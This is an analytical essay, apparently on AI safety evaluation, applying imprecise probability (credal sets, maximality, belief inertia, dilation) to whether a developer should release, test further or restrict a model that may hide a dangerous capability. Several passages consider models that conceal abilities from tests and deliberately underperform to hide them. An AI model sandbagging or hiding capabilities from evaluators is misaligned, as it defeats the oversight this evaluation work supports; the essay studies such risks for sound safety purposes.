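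A fixed default, such as "restrict unless release is required", has the advantage that outsiders can check whether the developer followed it. Anthropic's former policy worked much like this, since it applied stricter protections to any model not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold. Read literally, though, such a default can impose an option that the evidence rules out. Suppose d is 0.5 and p lies between 0.001 and 0.05. Continuing is then at least 13 better than restricting at every value of p, so both criteria exclude restriction. They don't require release either, because another round is worth running at most of those values. The default would therefore impose restriction, the only excluded option. To avoid this, it should choose only among permitted options and name a second choice for cases where restriction isn't permitted.

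Evidence on d is of limited help in choosing among the options. If d is uncertain, showing that it is at least 0.104 would exclude immediate release, but continuing and restricting would both remain permitted. To settle that choice, the team would need a round with d above about 0.64, because continuing would then be better than restricting even at p = 0.10. No round in the current range is that powerful, so the team would have to improve the test as well as study it. Evidence that a test is weak can't settle the choice in favour of restricting, because at p = 0.01 releasing is better than restricting whatever d is.

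### Can a developer cite whichever distribution suits it?

Under a permissive criterion, a developer that wants to release its model can search the credal set for a distribution that favours release and cite that one.

How far this works depends on d. If everyone agrees that d is 0.5, no value of p in the range makes immediate release the best option, so the developer has nothing to cite. If d might be as low as 0.01, the developer can cite p = 0.01 and d = 0.01, in effect arguing that the model is probably harmless and that the test is too weak to be worth running. Perversely, a developer with poor tests would then find it easier to justify skipping them than one with good tests.

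A regulator could remove some of this freedom by requiring the developer to be consistent, which E-admissibility and maximality don't do. A developer who assumes that d is 0.01 couldn't then also offer null results from similar earlier rounds as reassurance, because at that value they are almost no evidence.

A regulator could also ask for a reason behind each distribution. In an online question-and-answer session, *AMA* (2026), a reader asked Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends indeterminate beliefs, whether the set should contain every distribution that the evidence leaves open or only those with a "sponsor", meaning some consideration in their favor. DiGiovanni endorsed neither standard exactly. He suggested setting credences much as a precise Bayesian would and, whenever the choice among several distributions seems arbitrary, including them all. The developer's pair would probably still be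 allowed, since someone can honestly believe both that D is unlikely and that the test is weak.

Maximality is more open to this kind of abuse than E-admissibility. Suppose evaluators accept only the pairs on the straight line from p = 0.01 and d = 0.5 to p = 0.10 and d = 0.01, because models that have D are better at hiding it. Immediate release isn't the best option at any pair on that line, so E-admissibility excludes it, but maximality permits it. The developer can cite p = 0.10 and d = 0.01 to show that the round isn't worth running, then switch to p = 0.01 to show that restriction isn't worthwhile. A lottery with a 95% chance of running the round and a 5% chance of restricting would be better than immediate release at every pair on the line.

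A developer that reports a single probability can also choose 0.039 over 0.055 because the lower figure supports release rather than restriction, and readers may never learn that 0.055 was just as reasonable. If the developer publishes a range, readers can at least see that the evidence permitted other options.

A default that the developer adopts in advance is a stronger remedy. The default "restrict unless release is required" allows release only if it is the best option under every distribution in the set, so one favourable distribution is not enough. In the example with d = 0.5, this default could cause up to 33.8 in unnecessary loss if p is really 0.01, and users would bear part of that loss.

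The default also makes the limits of the range the point of dispute. If the developer can lower the highest value of p from 0.10 to 0.07, the criteria require another round and the default no longer applies. The default therefore works only if someone else sets the range, or if the developer must commit to the range before seeing which options it would permit.

### Does maximality waste information?

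Another complaint, from a 2026 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that maximality uses only the extremes of the set. This is correct for the range in the example. Expected losses are linear in p, so an option that is better than another at both 0.01 and 0.10 is also better everywhere in between. An evaluator could therefore replace the whole range with those two values, and maximality would permit the same options.

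E-admissibility does depend on the values in the middle of the range. The version of the limited release with the lower fixed part, 23, is the best option only when p is close to 0.04. If the set contained just the two end values, E-admissibility would exclude this version.

The critics' point has some intuitive force, because with d at 0.5, continuing is the better option over 72% of the range of p, and maximality does not reflect this. That percentage depends on the scale, however, and is 88% on a logarithmic scale. Both figures favour continuing here, but the scale matters much more when d is uncertain. Immediate release is then the best option for about 2.6% of the pairs of p and d on linear scales, and for about 25% on logarithmic scales. A critic who wants to dismiss the developer's convenient pair as an outlier would first have to justify using linear scales.

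In an earlier forum discussion, *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, one commenter would turn a forecast of 10% to 40% into 25% by weighting the two ends equally. Another replied that this sounded like a criticism of imprecise credences, not of maximality. That seems right, because averaging the ends of the evaluator's range gives the midpoint of 0.055 again.

A better objection concerns only the edges of the set. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that there is no sharp cutoff between plausible and implausible probabilities, and that maximality shouldn't be the only standard for judging actions by their outcomes. Under maximality, a distribution at the edge of the set can block a comparison just as one in the centre can. Evaluators can test how much a result depends on the edges by trimming the range. With d at 0.5, they would have to cut more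 than a quarter off the top of the range of p before restriction stopped being permitted, so that result doesn't depend on exactly where the boundary lies. The permission to release when d is uncertain is more fragile, because it disappears if the lower limit on d rises from 0.01 to 0.11.

DiGiovanni defends maximality on the grounds that permitting many options accurately reflects our ignorance. If the ranking of two options depends on an arbitrary choice between distributions, anyone who declares one of them better is claiming to know more than they do. In the *AMA* he calls a favourable verdict robust only if it doesn't depend on such arbitrary choices. When expected consequences don't settle a question, he doesn't think every option is acceptable, because people can still decide on other grounds, such as rules or promises. A developer can publicly commit to such grounds by setting a default.

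This is a good defence of maximality as a way to report evidence. DiGiovanni is mainly concerned with the effects of actions on the entire future, where he thinks cluelessness is very hard to escape. An evaluator has a narrower question and can often reduce their ignorance, so a report that both options are permitted should normally state what evidence would rule one out.

### Permitted steps that add up to a waste

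Suppose the evaluator runs the last round and gets a null result. By Bayes' rule, p now lies between about 0.005 and 0.053, so release has an expected loss between 5 and 53. Restriction still has a loss of 40, which makes it a permitted option again, and this time the evaluator chooses it. The total loss is 41, as it would have been if the round had revealed the capability. Restricting at the outset would have meant a loss of 40 in either case, so the round added 1 to the loss and its result made no difference.

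Elga's argument about the two tickets relies on a similar pattern. An evaluator with a single value of p would never waste the round this way, because if p is low enough to make the round worth running, a null result lowers it enough to make release the better option.

As a repair, Elga considers letting the choice itself narrow the set. After deciding to run the round, the evaluator would discard every value of p above 0.075, since those values favoured restricting. After a null result, the highest remaining value would be about 0.039, just under the threshold of 0.04, so the criteria would require release. This prevents the waste, but the evaluator has become more confident that the model is safe merely by deciding to test it. Elga compares this decision to choosing to wear a suede jacket, which shouldn't make anyone more confident of dry weather.

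The evaluator could instead plan at the start to release after a null result, and then keep to the plan. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Her earlier plan doesn't change what any option will pay her, so it can't change what is rational for her now. Similarly, two evaluators could have the same null result and the same range for p, though one made a plan and the other took over the file from someone else. They face identical losses, yet the plan would bind only the first. Elga raises the same difficulty for the view that a sequence of choices can be irrational even though each choice in it is rational.

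That is a serious problem for a general theory of rationality, but a much smaller one for developers. Elga accepts that people who dislike breaking their plans have a reason to keep them. Even if Sally has no reason to keep her plan, a developer that has published one does, because dropping it may lose the trust of regulators and customers.

Gamma-maximin avoids the waste in another way, if the evaluator thinks ahead. After a null result, the highest expected loss from release would be about 53, so the evaluator can predict that they would restrict anyway. They therefore restrict immediately and skip the round. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that his argument fails against the rule when it is used with this kind of foresight.

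Others reject the objection's demand that a rational person accept at least one of two bets that together guarantee a profit. Bradley and Steele defend rules that permit, but don't require, turning down both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong. Elga gives no further argument for his central premise that turning down both bets is irrational, and asks readers to picture someone doing it.

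An evaluator can avoid the loss without settling this dispute by comparing whole plans at the start. Running the round and then restricting regardless of the result is worse than restricting immediately under every distribution in the set, so this comparison excludes it under both criteria. The evaluator then has to follow the chosen plan, which is easier if someone else has a copy.

### Should the developer bear the burden of proof?

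If restriction is the default, the developer must show that release is safe. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) uses credal sets to work out when regulators can make such an arrangement succeed. In the paper's model, a company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence whose value depends on how the company's AI system performs in tests. The arrangement succeeds if companies that break the rules can't expect to recover the fee, while companies that comply can expect a profit.

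Each system has a probability distribution over test results, and the regulator forbids some of these distributions. Singh and colleagues prove that a successful set of licences exists exactly when the forbidden distributions form a closed convex set. Without convexity, a company could switch at random between two forbidden systems and produce results with a permitted distribution. In a simulation, they forbade three distributions and let a company mix them in equal parts. A regulator that tested against each of the three separately gave the company a valuable licence, while one that tested against every mixture of them did not.

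Under this arrangement, a company gains nothing by pointing to one distribution that suits it, because the regulator starts from the hypothesis that the company is breaking the rules, and the licence must be unprofitable under every forbidden distribution.

Hidden capabilities are a harder case because a dangerous model can also get a null result. Suppose the fee is 100 and the licence pays out only after a null result. If a dangerous model gets one with probability 1 − d, a payout above 100/(1 − d) would make dangerous models profitable. If d is 0.5, the payout limit is 200, and the developer of a harmless model can make a profit of up to 100. If d is 0.01, the limit is about 101, and the profit is at most about 1. If d could be zero, a dangerous model might produce the same results as a harmless one, and no licence could separate them. The arrangement therefore only works if d is known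 to be above some positive minimum, and the published evidence doesn't establish one for natural capabilities.

When Singh and colleagues work out who enters the market, they also assume that companies know for certain what kind of system they have. A developer may not know that its model has D. If it believed the model was harmless, it would expect a profit and buy the licence, and the incentive meant to keep dangerous models out would fail.

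The theorem thus gives conditions under which regulators can shift the burden of proof, but it doesn't establish that they should. The losses in the running example give a more direct reason to put the burden on the developer. When d is uncertain, restricting is never more than 33.8 worse than the best option, while releasing can be 60 worse. The developer is also usually best placed to build a more powerful test. But the first reason depends on the size of the loss from restricting. If that loss were 60 instead of 40, restricting could be about 54 worse than the best option and releasing only 46 worse.

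## Do unsuccessful attempts narrow the set?

Most rounds of elicitation end without a discovery, so a credal set is useful to an evaluator only if null results can change it. The usual way to update the set is to apply Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in it, a procedure called generalised conditioning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any distribution that gave the observed result a probability of zero is dropped, because Bayes' rule would otherwise divide by zero.

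When everyone agrees that d is 0.5 and the rounds are independent, this works well.

| Null results | Lowest p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 |
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0526 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0137 |
| 6 | 0.0002 | 0.0017 |

After six null results, the width of the interval has fallen from 0.09 to less than 0.002. The most worried member's odds of D are still 11 times the least worried member's, as they were before testing, because each null result halves both members' odds. The members still disagree, but about probabilities so small that the disagreement may no longer affect the decision.

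### What if the rounds can't find anything?

No published result shows that d stays above zero for natural capabilities, so suppose that d is unknown, lies between 0 and 0.5, and is the same in every round.

After six null results, the lowest value of p is about 0.0002, from the member who started at p = 0.01 and believes that d is 0.5. The highest is still 0.10, from the member who started there and believes that d is zero, because null results don't change that member's p. Six rounds of testing have therefore widened the interval from between 0.01 and 0.10 to between 0.0002 and 0.10.

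Only a failed round widens the interval, so this is not dilation, though it looks similar. In dilation, every possible result of an observation widens the interval. Here, if a round had found the capability, every remaining member would have put p at 1. Members that set d at zero would have dropped out, since they assigned a find zero probability.

Allowing d to be zero has a precedent in statistics, though it may seem too cautious. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* deals with data with missing parts and makes no assumptions about the process that removed them. An evaluator who doesn't know why a model's abilities do or don't show up in tests is in a similar position.

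A small minimum for d helps only a little. The next table starts from p = 0.10 and gives the highest remaining value of p.

| Minimum d | After 6 null results | After 60 null results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | practically 0 |

Raising the minimum from 0.01 to 0.1 does more for the evaluator than running another 54 rounds at 0.01.

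A precise Bayesian doesn't entirely escape this problem. Suppose p is 0.10 and d is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. Six null results lower p to about 0.053, and a thousand more would leave it there, because nearly all the remaining probability of D is in the case where d is 0 and testing is useless. If a second Bayesian instead spreads belief evenly over all values of d from 0 to 0.5, p falls to about 0.03 after six null results and 0.004 after sixty, when the first Bayesian's p would still be about 0.053. The second Bayesian's p keeps falling because an even spread gives zero probability to d being exactly 0.

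### Belief inertia

A similar failure can happen even when d is known, if the evaluator starts with no opinion about p, so that p could be anything strictly between 0 and 1. If d is 0.5, then after six null results the committee member who started at 64/65, or about 0.985, now puts p at 0.5, and the one who started at about 0.9998 puts it at 0.99. For any value between 0 and 1, and any number of null results, some member started high enough to end up at that value, so the interval still runs from 0 to 1.

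Philosophers call this belief inertia. A more powerful test doesn't prevent it. Each null result multiplies the odds of D by 1 − d, so as long as d is below 1, for any finite number of null results, a member with high enough initial odds will still have high odds afterwards.

Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, proved a related result about populations. Their example is a medical test given to many people to learn how common a disease is. If the test produces both false positives and false negatives, and the analyst starts from near-complete ignorance, then the bounds on the chance that the next person is ill stay at 0 and 1 no matter how many results are collected, even if errors are extremely rare.

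Elicitation differs from the medical test because, in the running example, a round never raises a false alarm. Under the same theorem, which holds for a standard set of priors described below, the lower bound can therefore rise above zero, but the upper bound stays at 1. A laboratory that tested a thousand models and found D in one could say that the chance of D in the next model is above zero, but not that it is below 1, because the test may have missed D in nearly all the others.

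James Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, accepts inertia in cases like these. He writes that "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some prior view about what the data would mean (quoted in Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*). According to the encyclopedia, Walley likewise thought it natural that a trivial starting point leads to a trivial conclusion, and he thought that priors *close* to complete ignorance can still lead to reasonable ones. Susanna Rinard goes further and denies that complete ignorance is ever a legitimate state of belief.

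These replies are reasonable for an evaluator's p, because few people who had studied a model would take p = 0.9998 seriously. But ruling out extreme values of p isn't always enough, as Vallinder proves for a coin of unknown bias. Suppose every member of the committee initially gives heads a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and the coin then lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Some member still gives heads a probability of 0.7, such as one who started at 0.75 and held that opinion as firmly as if they had already seen 3,000 heads in 4,000 tosses. However long the experiment runs, for every value between 0.2 and 0.8 some member is stubborn enough to still give heads that probability.

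In the running example, the member with d = 0 is stubborn in the same way. Limiting p to between 0.01 and 0.10 excludes extreme opinions about the model, but not about the test.

Vallinder also makes a more ambitious argument against people who say that a credal set must contain every distribution compatible with the evidence. Before any evidence arrives, almost no distribution is ruled out, so their initial set must represent near-complete ignorance about nearly every proposition. By the reasoning above, they remain that ignorant about a proposition unless the evidence logically settles it. To avoid this, they must either limit the initial set more strictly or allow some freedom in choosing it. Both go beyond the evidence, which is what they accused precise Bayesians of doing. Peden (2024), in *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, describes the same dilemma.

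An evaluator can accept this criticism and admit that the limit of 0.10 on p, and any minimum for d, are partly judgements. Bradley argues that some imprecise models still do better than precise probabilities overall, when we consider learning together with coherence and insensitivity to irrelevant details of presentation. But the admission weakens the argument for ranges that they follow only the evidence.

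### Can the evaluator discard bad predictors?

If stubborn members of the set cause the trouble, an obvious remedy is to remove those that predicted the evidence badly. The encyclopedia mentions this idea, and Vallinder gives a simple version that removes any member that assigned the observed result a probability at or below some threshold.

This remedy can work when p might be anything and d is known to be 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, six null results eliminate every member of the set with an initial p above about 0.91, and the highest remaining value after updating is about 0.14. That value depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.05 it would be about 0.30. At 0.01 the inertia would return, because every member assigns six null results a probability of at least 1/64 and so none would be eliminated.

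Vallinder points out that under this rule the order in which evidence arrives can affect the conclusion. The way the evaluator groups the evidence can also affect it. Every member assigned each null result a probability above 0.5, so an evaluator who updates after every round eliminates no members, while one who updates on all six results together eliminates at least one. A testing team could therefore change the official upper limit on p by filing one report instead of six.

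Vallinder also warns that the rule can eliminate every member of the set. In the running example, no member assigns a probability above 0.05 to finding a dangerous capability in the next round. With a threshold of 0.1, finding one would eliminate them all and leave the evaluator with no beliefs.

Most importantly, the rule removes the wrong members when d is the problem. The member who believes that d is zero gave six null results a probability of 1, the best prediction on the committee. The member with p = 0.10 and d = 0.5 made the worst prediction, giving them a probability of about 0.90. A threshold high enough to remove anyone would remove that member first and keep the one who believes that d is zero.

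Vallinder finds it more promising to keep all the members but give them weights that change with the evidence. This would help with the coin, where the tosses would quickly reduce the weight of the member that gives heads a probability of 75%. It would do little here if the weights followed predictive success, because 0.90 and 1 are so close. Null results carry almost no information about d when D is unlikely. Better information about d has to come from other sources, such as planted abilities or two teams whose discoveries can be compared.

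Changing the updating rule is another option. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, show that generalised conditioning and the Geometric rule both fail to learn without prior information, however strong the data. Dempster's rule, which Lohn uses to combine experts' opinions, does learn. If the evaluator starts with no opinion about p and d is 0.5, Dempster's rule gives D a Plausibility of 1/64 (about 0.016) after six null results. But someone who started at p = 0.9 and used Bayes' rule would reach 0.12, so 0.016 isn't an upper limit on what a reasonable person could believe. Gong and Meng also show that either Dempster's rule or the Geometric rule can widen an interval while the other narrows it on the same evidence, and conclude that choosing a rule takes careful judgement.

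### Does slow learning cost anything?

A committee that learns slowly may also make worse decisions. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis tested this in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* by having computer programs bet on tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Each test had 1,000 games, and the programs saw four new tosses before each bet. One program was an ordinary Bayesian that started with an even spread over the possible biases. The others used a set of priors with nine different decision rules.

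The ordinary Bayesian made significantly more money on average. Some of the other programs matched it for some biases, but none beat it for any bias. It was also better at avoiding net losses. Even a few tosses carried useful information, and the programs with sets of priors were slower to act on it. A narrower set would have improved their results but represented their initial ignorance less faithfully.

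This is good evidence against using very wide sets for problems like the coin, but elicitation is less favourable to the precise Bayesian. A program with a bad prior about the coin soon corrects it, because each toss directly shows what the coin did. A null result may show only that the test was weak, so an evaluator with an overconfident prior about d could run null rounds indefinitely without discovering the error.

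### Predicting the next attempt

Walley devised a model that starts from complete ignorance about the next observation and still learns. It applies to a series of trials that each either succeed or fail, such as repeated attempts to get a model to complete a dangerous task. The version for two outcomes is the imprecise beta model, and the version for more than two is the imprecise Dirichlet model. (Beta and Dirichlet distributions are standard ways to describe beliefs about unknown proportions.)

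The idea is to add a few imaginary trials to the real ones. Let s be the number of imaginary trials, which the evaluator chooses in advance. One extreme member of the committee treats them all as failures and another treats them all as successes. After n real trials with a successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds lies between

a/(n + s) and (a + s)/(n + s).

Before any trials, the probability that the next attempt succeeds can be anywhere from 0 to 1. After n failures and no successes, its upper limit is s/(n + s), where s is the weight given to the prior. With s = 2, the upper limit is about 0.02 after 100 failures and 0.001 after 1,998.

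The model avoids inertia because each committee member's opinion has the weight of only two imaginary trials, compared with 4,000 for the member who held out against the coin. Bernard's tutorial *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2006) explains that as this weight, s, approaches zero, the members learn too quickly and become overconfident, while as s grows without limit, the committee comes to include every possible opinion and no amount of data narrows the range.

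Walley suggested values of s such as 1 or 2, but engineers have found these too low for rare dangers. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, studied systems with backup components that can all fail together. In their example, an analyst initially expects about 1.5% of failures to involve three of the four components. Of the 36 recorded failures, 35 involved one component and one involved two. With s = 2, the estimate for triple failures drops below 0.1%, which they consider far too fast a reaction to finding none in the records. They suggest letting s range from 1 to 10, which puts the upper estimate here at about 0.3%.

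To choose the larger value, they ask how many uneventful trials it would take to halve the analyst's upper probability, and use that number as s. This method would suit evaluators too. An evaluator who answers "ten" would have an upper limit of about 0.09 after 100 failures, rather than 0.02.

Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, offer an alternative that doesn't require choosing s. In their model, the upper probability that the next attempt succeeds after n failures is 1/n, or 0.01 after 100 failures. The model also allows for outcomes that nobody has thought of. If the 100 failures were of four different kinds, the upper probability that the next attempt produces a new kind of outcome is 0.04. This figure depends on how finely the evaluator classifies failures, a dependence Walley designed his model to avoid, so two teams with identical transcripts could report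 different upper probabilities.

### What the 0.02 refers to

The upper limit of 0.02 applies to pd, the probability that the next attempt succeeds, not to p, the probability that D is present. A model that certainly has the capability but reveals it in one attempt out of a thousand would probably fail all of the first 100. A limit on pd helps the evaluator decide whether to run another round, but it doesn't show how likely the model is to be dangerous.

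The limit also applies to only one attempt, and the users of a released model will make a great many. With s = 2, the upper probability of at least one success in the next m attempts, after n failures, is

1 − n(n + 1) / [(n + m)(n + m + 1)].

After 1,998 failures, the upper probability that the next attempt succeeds is 0.001. The upper probability of at least one success in the next 1,998 attempts is 0.75, and for ten times as many attempts it is 0.99. An evaluator who reports only the figure for a single attempt could give a very misleading impression of what will happen after release.

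Scoring errors can undo even the single-attempt result. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) prove in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* that if the grading software might overlook a success, the upper limit on the probability of a real success returns to 1, however small the chance of an oversight and however many failures the software has recorded. The reason is again an extreme member of the set, a prior under which every attempt was almost certain to succeed and the recorded failures are therefore probably grading errors.

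This matters less in practice than it sounds. In one of their examples, with 35 observations and an error rate of 20%, the estimated probability appears to be about 0.34 for almost every committee member. It rises to 1 only for members who initially expected more than 99.999% of outcomes to be of the type in question. Excluding those members would be easier to defend than excluding the member who thinks d is zero, because competent evaluators sometimes run tests that can't detect what they are looking for.

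### When someone invents a new method

Walley's model, like Coolen and Augustin's, connects past attempts to future ones by assuming that the trials are exchangeable, meaning that the order of their results doesn't affect the probability. For example, a sequence with one success in 101 attempts must be equally probable whether the success comes first, last or anywhere in between.

The assumption that a success is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence is plausible if a team samples 101 answers to the same prompt from the same model under the same settings. It fails if the first 100 attempts use prompting and the last uses fine-tuning, because a success is then more likely to come last. In *The Elicitation Game*, for example, only fine-tuning recovered the coding ability from the circuit-broken model. A team that had tried 1,998 prompts on that model without success could have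 correctly calculated an upper limit of 0.001 on the probability that the next prompt would work, and then succeeded as soon as it tried fine-tuning.

Troffaes and colleagues note a similar difficulty with machines. Components in different states of health fail at different rates, so an analyst can't always treat them as interchangeable.

Strictly, the evaluator should start a new count for each new method, with an upper limit of 1 before the first attempt. That is too pessimistic if the methods have something in common. The evaluator could instead count 100 failed prompts as, say, ten failed fine-tuning attempts, which with s = 2 gives an upper limit of about 0.17. But the ten-to-one ratio is a guess about how the methods are related, much like a guess about d.

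It may also matter when the evaluator hears about the new method. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that if beliefs can be inert, a person's final opinion may depend on whether they became aware of a new possibility before or after seeing the evidence. Two evaluators with the same test results and the same knowledge of methods could then hold different credal sets because one learned about fine-tuning before the tests and the other after. Xu finds this hard to accept, and a regulator comparing their reports probably would too. A developer can reduce the problem by recording which methods its team knew about when it set the original range, and by setting the range again from the beginning, with all the old results, whenever a new method appears.

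## Can a test result widen the set whichever way it comes out?

A null result can widen an evaluator's interval for p, but some tests widen it whatever the result. Statisticians call this dilation. More precisely, a test dilates D if every possible result would leave an interval for D that extends beyond the earlier one at both ends.

Suppose everyone agrees that p is exactly 0.03, rather than somewhere between 0.01 and 0.10. A team gives the model a set of difficult biology questions. The score will be either normal or low, meaning worse than the model's other abilities would suggest. Everyone agrees that the probability of a low score is 0.5, but nobody knows how to interpret a low score. The model may be unable to do this kind of work, which would make D less likely, or it may be deliberately underperforming to hide something, which would make D more likely.

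Write a for the probability of D after a low score and b for the probability after a normal one. The two results are equally likely, so a and b must average 0.03:

0.5a + 0.5b = 0.03, and therefore b = 0.06 − a.

Neither can be negative, so a can be anything from 0 to 0.06. The credal set has one member for each value of a, and the table shows three of them.

| Member's view | Before the test | After a low score | After a normal score |
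|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models never score low | 0.03 | 0 | 0.06 |
| The score has nothing to do with D | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Dangerous models always score low | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0 |

Whatever the score, the evaluator's probability widens from exactly 0.03 to an interval from 0 to 0.06. Before the test, release was better than restriction because 0.03 is below the threshold of 0.04. Afterwards, the evaluator can't say which is better and might reasonably prefer not to have run the test.

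The interval is this wide because the evaluator knows nothing about how the score and D are related. The general limits on joint probabilities put the chance that a model both has D and scores low between 0 and 0.03, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0 to 0.06. An evaluator who knew just as little about low scores but started from the usual range of 0.01 to 0.10 would get 0 to 0.20 after either result.

### When does a test dilate?

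The conditions for dilation depend on a ratio that measures how strongly the result and D are connected:

S = P(D and low) / (P(D) × P(low)).

S is above 1 if a low score makes D more likely, below 1 if it makes D less likely, and 1 if the two are independent. In the example, S ranges from 0 to 2. When S is below 1, the same ratio for a normal score is above 1, and vice versa.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, proved that dilation occurs if, for every possible result, at least one of the members that start with the lowest probability of D has S below 1 and at least one of those that start with the highest has S above 1. Each result then lowers the probability of D for the first member and raises it for the second, so the interval widens. In the example, all members start at 0.03, so each has both the lowest and the highest starting probability. The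 member with a = 0.01 has an S of 1/3 for a low score and 5/3 for a normal one, and the member with a = 0.05 has 5/3 for a low score and 1/3 for a normal one, so the condition holds for both results.

They also proved that dilation requires each result to raise the probability of D under some members of the set and lower it under others. After any result, a member at the bottom of the new interval must have S below 1 for that result, and a member at the top must have S above 1. If the set is closed and convex, it must also contain a member under which D and the result are independent. The example also meets these requirements. After a low score, the bottom member has an S of 0 and the top member has an S of 2, and these values are reversed after a normal score. Under the member with a = 0.03, D and the score are independent.

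So when everyone starts from the same p, a test with two results dilates D exactly when some members think a low score raises the probability of D and others think it lowers it. When they start from different values, the disagreement also has to be strong enough. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, give an exact condition for tests with two results. The reasoning behind it is that a member's probability of D after a result is its earlier probability multiplied by S. To finish below where anyone started, a member needs

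S < (lowest earlier probability in the set) / (this member's earlier probability),

and to finish above where anyone started, it needs S to be greater than the highest earlier probability divided by its own.

Suppose one expert starts at 0.025 and finds low scores reassuring, while another starts at 0.035 and finds them alarming. A low score lowers the first expert's estimate and raises the second's by the same amount. A normal score moves each estimate equally far in the opposite direction.

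| Size of the shift | Before | After a low score | After a normal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.025 to 0.035 | 0.005 to 0.055 | 0.015 to 0.045 |
| 0.008 | 0.025 to 0.035 | 0.017 to 0.043 | 0.027 to 0.033 |

The larger shift dilates D. With the smaller one, a normal score brings the experts closer together, so the test doesn't dilate D even though they still disagree about what a low score means. To dilate D here, the shift has to be larger than the 0.01 gap between the experts' starting points.

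Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* gives a simpler necessary condition for dilation. For each result, all members near the bottom of the new interval must have S below 1, and all those near the top must have S above 1. Pedersen and Wheeler thought this condition characterised dilation in every case, but Nielsen and Stewart (2021) showed in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* that it is necessary without being sufficient. In their counterexample, an interval from 0.25 to 0.63 becomes 0.06 to 0.92 after one result and 0.27 to 0.83 after the other. The second result doesn't count as dilation because the bottom of the interval rises slightly, but it still leaves an evaluator with a much wider interval than before.

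### Is dilation a reason to reject imprecise probabilities?

Some philosophers think so, and they usually argue for it with coin examples. In a puzzle that Pedersen and Wheeler discuss, someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, hides both, and truthfully announces whether they match. If the second coin lands heads with probability β, then the probability that the fair coin landed heads is β given a match and 1 − β given a mismatch. Since β could be almost anything, either announcement widens the probability of heads on the fair coin from exactly 1/2 to nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

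The philosopher Roger White considers this puzzle a decisive counterexample to imprecise probabilities. It seems impossible to learn anything about a fair coin by hearing that it matches a coin one knows nothing about, so the probability ought to stay at 1/2. But it can stay there only if β is 1/2, which would mean having a precise opinion about the unknown coin.

James Joyce replies that the announcement is "highly evidentially relevant", even to someone who is entirely ignorant about the second coin. If β were known to be 0.9, for example, hearing that the coins match should raise the probability of heads on the fair coin to 0.9. Every value of β except 1/2 makes the announcement informative, but the listener doesn't know whether it should raise or lower the probability of heads. Joyce also points out that keeping the probability at 1/2 will appeal mainly to people who spread belief evenly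 over unknown possibilities, which already caused trouble in the cube factory example.

According to Pedersen and Wheeler, White and Joyce are each half right. Independence and irrelevance are no longer equivalent when probabilities are imprecise, and irrelevance can hold in only one direction. An imprecise model can therefore treat the announcement and the fair coin as dependent and still leave the estimate for the fair coin at 1/2. But the modeller then has to build one set for estimating the coin from the announcement and another for estimating the announcement from the coin.

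They defend the 1/2 with a series of bets. In each, a player guesses how the fair coin landed and wins or loses one euro, but the bet counts only when the coins match. A player who always guesses heads could go bankrupt against an opponent who chose a suitable β. A player who decides each guess by tossing another fair coin has an expected loss of zero whatever β is. This supports guessing at random, but someone whose interval has widened can do that too, so it doesn't show that 1/2 is still the right probability.

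This compromise isn't available for the low score anyway. The example has the same structure as Peter Walley's case of a fair coin tossed twice, where the second toss may depend on the first. Nobody knows how strong the dependence is or which way it goes. Seeing the second toss widens the probability that the first landed heads from 1/2 to anything between 0 and 1. Pedersen and Wheeler call this a clear and uncontroversial case of dilation, and think it reasonable to accept the wider interval.

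*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* gives a less contrived example. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, enter a clinical trial that randomly assigns one of them to treatment I and the other to treatment II. Before the assignment, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is 1/2, by symmetry. Once Oreta knows which treatment she has, the symmetry is gone, and if she knows nothing about the treatments, the probability could be anything. The original 1/2 was correct, but it came from the random assignment and reflected no medical knowledge.

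The evaluator's 0.03 is similar. It averages over two results that nobody knows how to interpret, and their errors cancel only while the score is unknown. In a comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis argued that dilation reveals existing uncertainty about how two events are related, rather than adding more. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed, and called dilation a "diagnostic" for indeterminacy that was there from the start.

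This seems the right way to understand the low score. An evaluator who still reported 0.03 afterwards would be claiming to know that D is unrelated to the score. Henry Kyburg's theory of probability recommends something close to this, because it always selects the most precise estimate, but it conflicts with Bayesian updating for that reason. Switching to Dempster's rule or the Geometric rule wouldn't help either, because the choice of rule matters when the probability of the observed result is imprecise, and here it is exactly 0.5.

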